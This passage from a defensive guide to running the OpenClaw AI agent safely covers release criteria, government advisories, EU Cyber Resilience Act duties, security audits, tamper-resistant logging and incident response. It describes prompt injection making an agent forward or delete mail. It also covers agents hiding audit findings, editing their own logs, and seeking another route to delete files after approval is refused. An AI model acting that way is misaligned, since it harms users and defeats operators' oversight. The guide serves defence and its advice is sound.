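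The new setup is also less convenient. The mail agent can't follow a link to track a parcel, and the research agent can't use an email for context. The shell agent can't download packages, so the operator has to install them before the task. Maintaining three virtual machines is a lot of work for one household. Someone who mainly wants email summaries could keep only the mail agent and give it a separate mailbox, with rules that forward the school's messages but not the bank's. That agent would be less helpful, but an attacker who took control of it could read much less email.

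## Deciding on release or adoption, and monitoring afterwards

The tests described so far help a developer decide whether to offer the tool to more people, and help a user or organisation decide whether to install it. It helps to write down what counts as a pass or a failure before testing starts, because someone who has spent a week setting up an agent will be tempted to excuse a bad result. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives similar advice to organisations considering OpenClaw.

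### Where the agent may run

The table gives criteria for four settings. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it. Regulated data means records with special legal protection, such as medical files.

| Setting | Evidence required | Permissions allowed | Findings that mean no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable test machine | The firewall blocks private networks, and the machine returns to a saved state | Any tool, with fake data and a model key that has a low spending limit | A real password on the machine, or a route to the home or office network |
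| Personal computer | Outsiders can't reach the gateway, forbidden actions fail when tried, and a backup restores correctly | A virtual machine or separate account, a few chosen folders, and email drafts | Injected text completes an action nobody can undo, or the installed version no longer gets security fixes |
| Shared team service | Logs name the person behind each request, and someone receives the alerts | One narrow job per agent, using data every member may see | People with different access rights share a gateway |
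| Systems holding regulated data | Independent review of the installed version, legal approval and a rehearsed recovery | No live data for an experimental agent; limited read access for a product built for such data | The agent is experimental, or outside text can cause data to leave |

The right row depends on the data the agent can reach, whatever hardware it runs on. If a dentist wants an agent to answer appointment emails, the inbox probably contains patients' medical details, so the last row applies even if the agent runs on a personal laptop. The dentist can still try it on a test machine with invented patients to find out whether it would save time.

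Many failures can be fixed, and the operator can then repeat the test, but others come from the tool's design. For example, OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway, so no setting will make a single gateway safe for colleagues who mustn't see one another's files.

Testers should check that a control works by attempting the action it forbids. IMDA warns that a network restriction may look correct in the configuration but have no effect because of other system settings. To test approval prompts, it suggests asking the agent to clean up a folder. The agent should show what it intends to delete and wait for approval. The tester should then refuse, to see whether the agent stops or looks for another way to delete the files.

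### What governments have advised

The strict last row matches official advice in Singapore. IMDA recommends keeping the open-source version of OpenClaw away from critical systems and sensitive data, and advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions. *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), repeats the advice about sensitive data and tells organisations to check for themselves whether variants such as NanoClaw and NemoClaw meet their needs.

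On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw. A government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cites that warning and discusses which European laws might apply. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with high-impact capabilities to identify and reduce systemic risks, which far-reaching autonomy could create. The answer also says the Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms, may be relevant. These duties fall on large companies and do little to help someone deciding whether to install a free agent at home.

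China's official bodies published several warnings in March 2026. On 10 March, the national emergency response centre described OpenClaw's default security settings as relatively weak (TechNode, *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). The next day, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing official updates and limiting internet exposure (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026). Guidelines of 22 March advised individuals to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). IMDA, however, warns against relying on basic containers alone.

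None of this published guidance bans OpenClaw, but the reported restrictions on state bodies went further. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it on their personal phones either. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026).

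Official warnings can also be out of date. Cui describes a Chinese alert that said remote access needed no authentication, although OpenClaw's developers had changed that default in late January. The alert was still useful to anyone running an old version.

### When to widen a release

A developer can invite a few testers before publishing the code, but can't control who downloads it afterwards. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks (separate copies of the code) on GitHub by 26 August 2026. Staging a public release therefore means controlling what a standard installation can do. An early version might read only a single folder and leave shell access in a separate package. The developer would add shell access to the standard version only after outsiders had tried and failed to break its restrictions.

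Before promoting the tool to inexperienced users, the developer should test a fresh installation with its default settings. The tool should ignore messages from strangers and require approval for irreversible actions, even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. If the tool is safe only after the user edits a configuration file, it isn't ready for people who don't know the file exists.

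Warnings are most useful at the moment the user grants a permission. When a user connects a mailbox, for example, the installer could display the warning "Anyone who can email you may be able to make this agent forward or delete your mail." Users wouldn't learn this from a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

The developer also needs a private channel for vulnerability reports and a rule for what to publish. OpenClaw's *Incident response* promises coordinated disclosure for critical and high-severity incidents, with a CVE where appropriate. Low-risk findings may appear only in the release notes, so operators can't rely entirely on vulnerability scanners. After shipping a fix, the maintainers check that the released files contain it and review why they didn't detect the problem earlier.

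Users need to know which versions still receive fixes. OpenClaw's long-term support version also received the Trail of Bits fixes, so a cautious operator could get them without adopting the rebuilt version 2.0.

Automatic updates are harder to judge because they protect people who would never install a fix themselves, which is most people, but also let whoever controls the update run code on every installation. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) cites the compromise in late 2025 of several packages on npm, the registry through which many JavaScript programs receive updates, and advises turning off automatic downloads and reviewing packages first.

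Few households can review a package, so automatic security fixes are probably the smaller risk for them, provided the program verifies each update's signature. An organisation can install the update on one machine, repeat its main tests and then update the rest within a few days. Both need a recent backup. Help Net Security advised making one before moving to OpenClaw 2.0, which changed how the program stores sessions.

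### Who is responsible once installation is easy

Open-source developers can reasonably argue that a plain "experimental" label leaves the risk with the user. They give the software away, often after unpaid work, and they disclose its problems. If they had to answer for everything a stranger did with it, many would stop publishing. Experts also need somewhere to try unfinished tools.

That argument depends on users having read and understood the warning. OpenClaw's developers have since simplified setup for beginners and dropped the word "experiment". In a post about the project's security, its founder writes that companies now run it in production, but that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is "safe by default". In May, IMDA was still calling OpenClaw an experimental system.

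Some users never see the developers' warnings. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice to its campus, describes platforms that offer one-click deployment and people on social media who install OpenClaw for a fee. An untrustworthy installer could steal keys or leave a backdoor, and an honest one may choose settings the customer doesn't understand.

The label can fairly shift responsibility for a risk the user knew about and could have avoided, but it is a poor excuse for a dangerous default the user never saw. IMDA similarly says that giving OpenClaw broader capabilities "should be an intentional decision". A project, hosting company or paid installer that removes the technical obstacles to installation should also provide the caution those obstacles used to encourage. China's March guidelines take this approach by asking cloud providers to carry out security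 assessments and strengthen the basic protection of their servers.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, assigns responsibility mainly by commercial role. Calling software "experimental" isn't enough to exempt it. Article 4(3) lets developers release unfinished software that doesn't comply with the Act, but only for testing, for a limited period, and with a visible notice that it doesn't comply. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

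The European Commission says the Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. According to Open Source For You, guidance published in July counts paid enterprise editions as commercial, along with donations that users effectively have to make to get essential updates. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects market authorities to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

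The Act also created the role of open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) gives stewards narrower duties than manufacturers.

| Who | Role under the Act | What they must report |
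|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who contributes code to someone else's project | None | Nothing |
| Individual who publishes an agent and earns nothing from it | None | Nothing |
| Foundation that supports an agent intended for commercial use | Steward | Exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it helps develop the software; severe incidents affecting development systems it provides |
| Company that sells a product containing the agent | Manufacturer | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product, including those in components |

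The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, because companies build products on the software and the foundation helps develop it. Under the Act's recitals, financial support from a manufacturer such as OpenAI doesn't by itself make a project commercial. Charging for the software could make the foundation a manufacturer. FSFE (2026), a free-software association, stresses that a company using a volunteer's code cannot force the volunteer to become a steward.

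NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour report for a severe incident. Article 24 doesn't restate these deadlines for stewards, but a steward would be wise to prepare for them.

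The duty covers flaws that attackers are already using, so none of the 24 vulnerabilities in the Trail of Bits audit became reportable just because auditors found it. It is less clear whether the duty covers successful prompt injections. OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, but that is their own rule for sorting reports, and a European regulator could take a different view.

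According to the Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, affected users should also hear about these problems, so operators may get earlier notice of attacks. The Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines, so enforcement against them is light. Their main duty under Article 24, to maintain a documented security policy, begins only in December 2027, according to Sorena, a compliance vendor.

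### What a configuration audit can and cannot find

After installation, the operator has to notice when the agent's settings no longer match the ones they approved. The `openclaw security audit` command in OpenClaw reads the configuration and file permissions and lists risky settings. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends using it after every configuration change and before opening the agent to a network.

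The audit's most useful findings concern settings that look protective but aren't. For example, an operator may have configured a Docker sandbox but left sandboxing off, or disabled the file-writing tools but kept an unrestricted shell, which can also write files. The audit reports dangerous combinations too, such as an agent that has file tools in a chat group open to everyone.

According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the ordinary audit doesn't contact the running gateway. A deeper mode tries to contact it and also runs checks supplied by plugins. The automatic repair option mostly closes open groups and tightens file permissions. It doesn't replace passwords, disable tools, remove plugins or close an exposed gateway, so the operator has to fix many of the worst findings by hand.

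Operators can hide audit findings they have decided to accept. An agent that can run shell commands without approval can hide findings too, because OpenClaw applies only its ordinary command rules to such changes. The audit always shows a notice when findings are hidden, but an operator who expects a few hidden findings could easily ignore it. Saving each report on another machine and comparing it with the previous one makes newly hidden findings easier to spot.

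A clean audit report is weak evidence of how the agent behaves. *Security audit command reference*, a third-party guide, notes that the command doesn't search source code for vulnerabilities. None of OpenClaw's listed checks tests whether the model obeys injected text, or whether a mailbox password allows more access than the agent needs. A poisoned memory note could also pass, because its file permissions may be correct.

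### Logs, alerts and retesting

IMDA recommends enforcing logging, network rules and the emergency stop from a system the agent can't change. An injected command can edit any log the agent's account can write to. OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder by default, which a restart may clear. Moving them to a permanent folder keeps them through a restart, but the agent can still edit them. Sending each entry to a second machine immediately protects the logs from the agent, provided its account there can add entries but not change or delete them.

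The agent's own log is also only one source of evidence. On path 7 of the worked example, the assistant put an account number into a web address, and a network proxy would record that request even if the agent's log were missing. The mail provider's records can show messages and logins that the agent's log leaves out. These logs contain private information, so few people should have access to them.

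Alerts should be rare enough that someone reads them. Good triggers include:

- a change to the agent's instruction files, permissions or scheduled tasks
- a blocked connection to an unfamiliar address
- a message to a new recipient
- any use of a fake credential planted on the machine

The alert should reach the operator without passing through the agent or its chat account, because an attacker who controls either could suppress the alert. IMDA advises against long unsupervised runs for an agent with a shell. A household with nobody to watch the agent at night can stop it until morning.

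Each change to the agent makes some earlier results unreliable, but the operator rarely has to repeat everything.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Injection tests, tests for harm without an attacker, and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| Skill, plugin or tool server | Review of the new files, the isolated trial and the persistence test |
| Permission or connected account | The count of attack paths, and attempts at each forbidden action |
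| Agent version | Configuration audit, access tests from outside and sandbox tests |

A model provider may update a model without changing its name. If the provider offers a fixed version, the operator can choose it so that any change of model is visible. Otherwise, the operator can run a short set of injection tests every month to check for changes in behavior.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

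An operator who finds a sent message that nobody requested should act without waiting to find out whether the agent made a mistake or is under a stranger's control.

1. **Stop the agent.** Shut down the gateway and any program that restarts it automatically. Leave the computer on, because restarting it may erase the logs.
2. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network. For a virtual machine, do this from the host, where an attacker inside has less influence.
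3. **Revoke credentials.** Use a different, clean device. Start with the email account, which can reset other passwords, then end active sessions and replace the gateway token, chat logins and model keys. Other computers and scripts that connect to the gateway need the new token too.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the whole disk if possible, or at least the logs, conversation transcripts, configuration and memory files. Record the software version and the times of suspicious events, and save the mail provider's records before they expire.
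5. **Inspect memory and settings.** Work on the copy. Look for new instructions, scheduled tasks, saved approvals, plugins and hidden audit findings, and compare them with the last version known to be good. The aim is to learn when the compromise began.
6. **Rebuild.** Install a patched version on a clean system with new credentials. Read each memory and instruction file before restoring it, then repeat the relevant tests before reconnecting any accounts.

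OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* follows roughly the same order up to the inspection, except that it leaves collecting evidence until last. It tells the operator to rerun the security audit and confirm that no critical findings remain, but it doesn't include a rebuild. That may be enough when independent logs show that nobody got in. But if a stranger's code may have run, the machine could contain a backdoor that the audit doesn't look for. CSA Singapore advises rebuilding from a known-good state and checking persistent memory and connected services.

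People who handle incidents also disagree about when to save evidence. *Agent Incident Runbook*, a personal checklist for a single machine, recommends saving it before containment because hurried repairs can destroy the only record of what happened. Waiting is riskier when credentials have been stolen, because the thief can use them from another computer while the operator copies files. Revoking the credentials from a clean device leaves the evidence on the affected machine intact. If the agent runs in a virtual machine that can save its state in a few seconds, the operator can do that before revoking them.

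Choosing a backup to restore needs similar care. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) introduced full backups, which make recovery easier but may also contain whatever an attacker planted. If an injected note entered the agent's memory on Monday and the operator noticed on Friday, restoring Thursday's backup would bring the note back.
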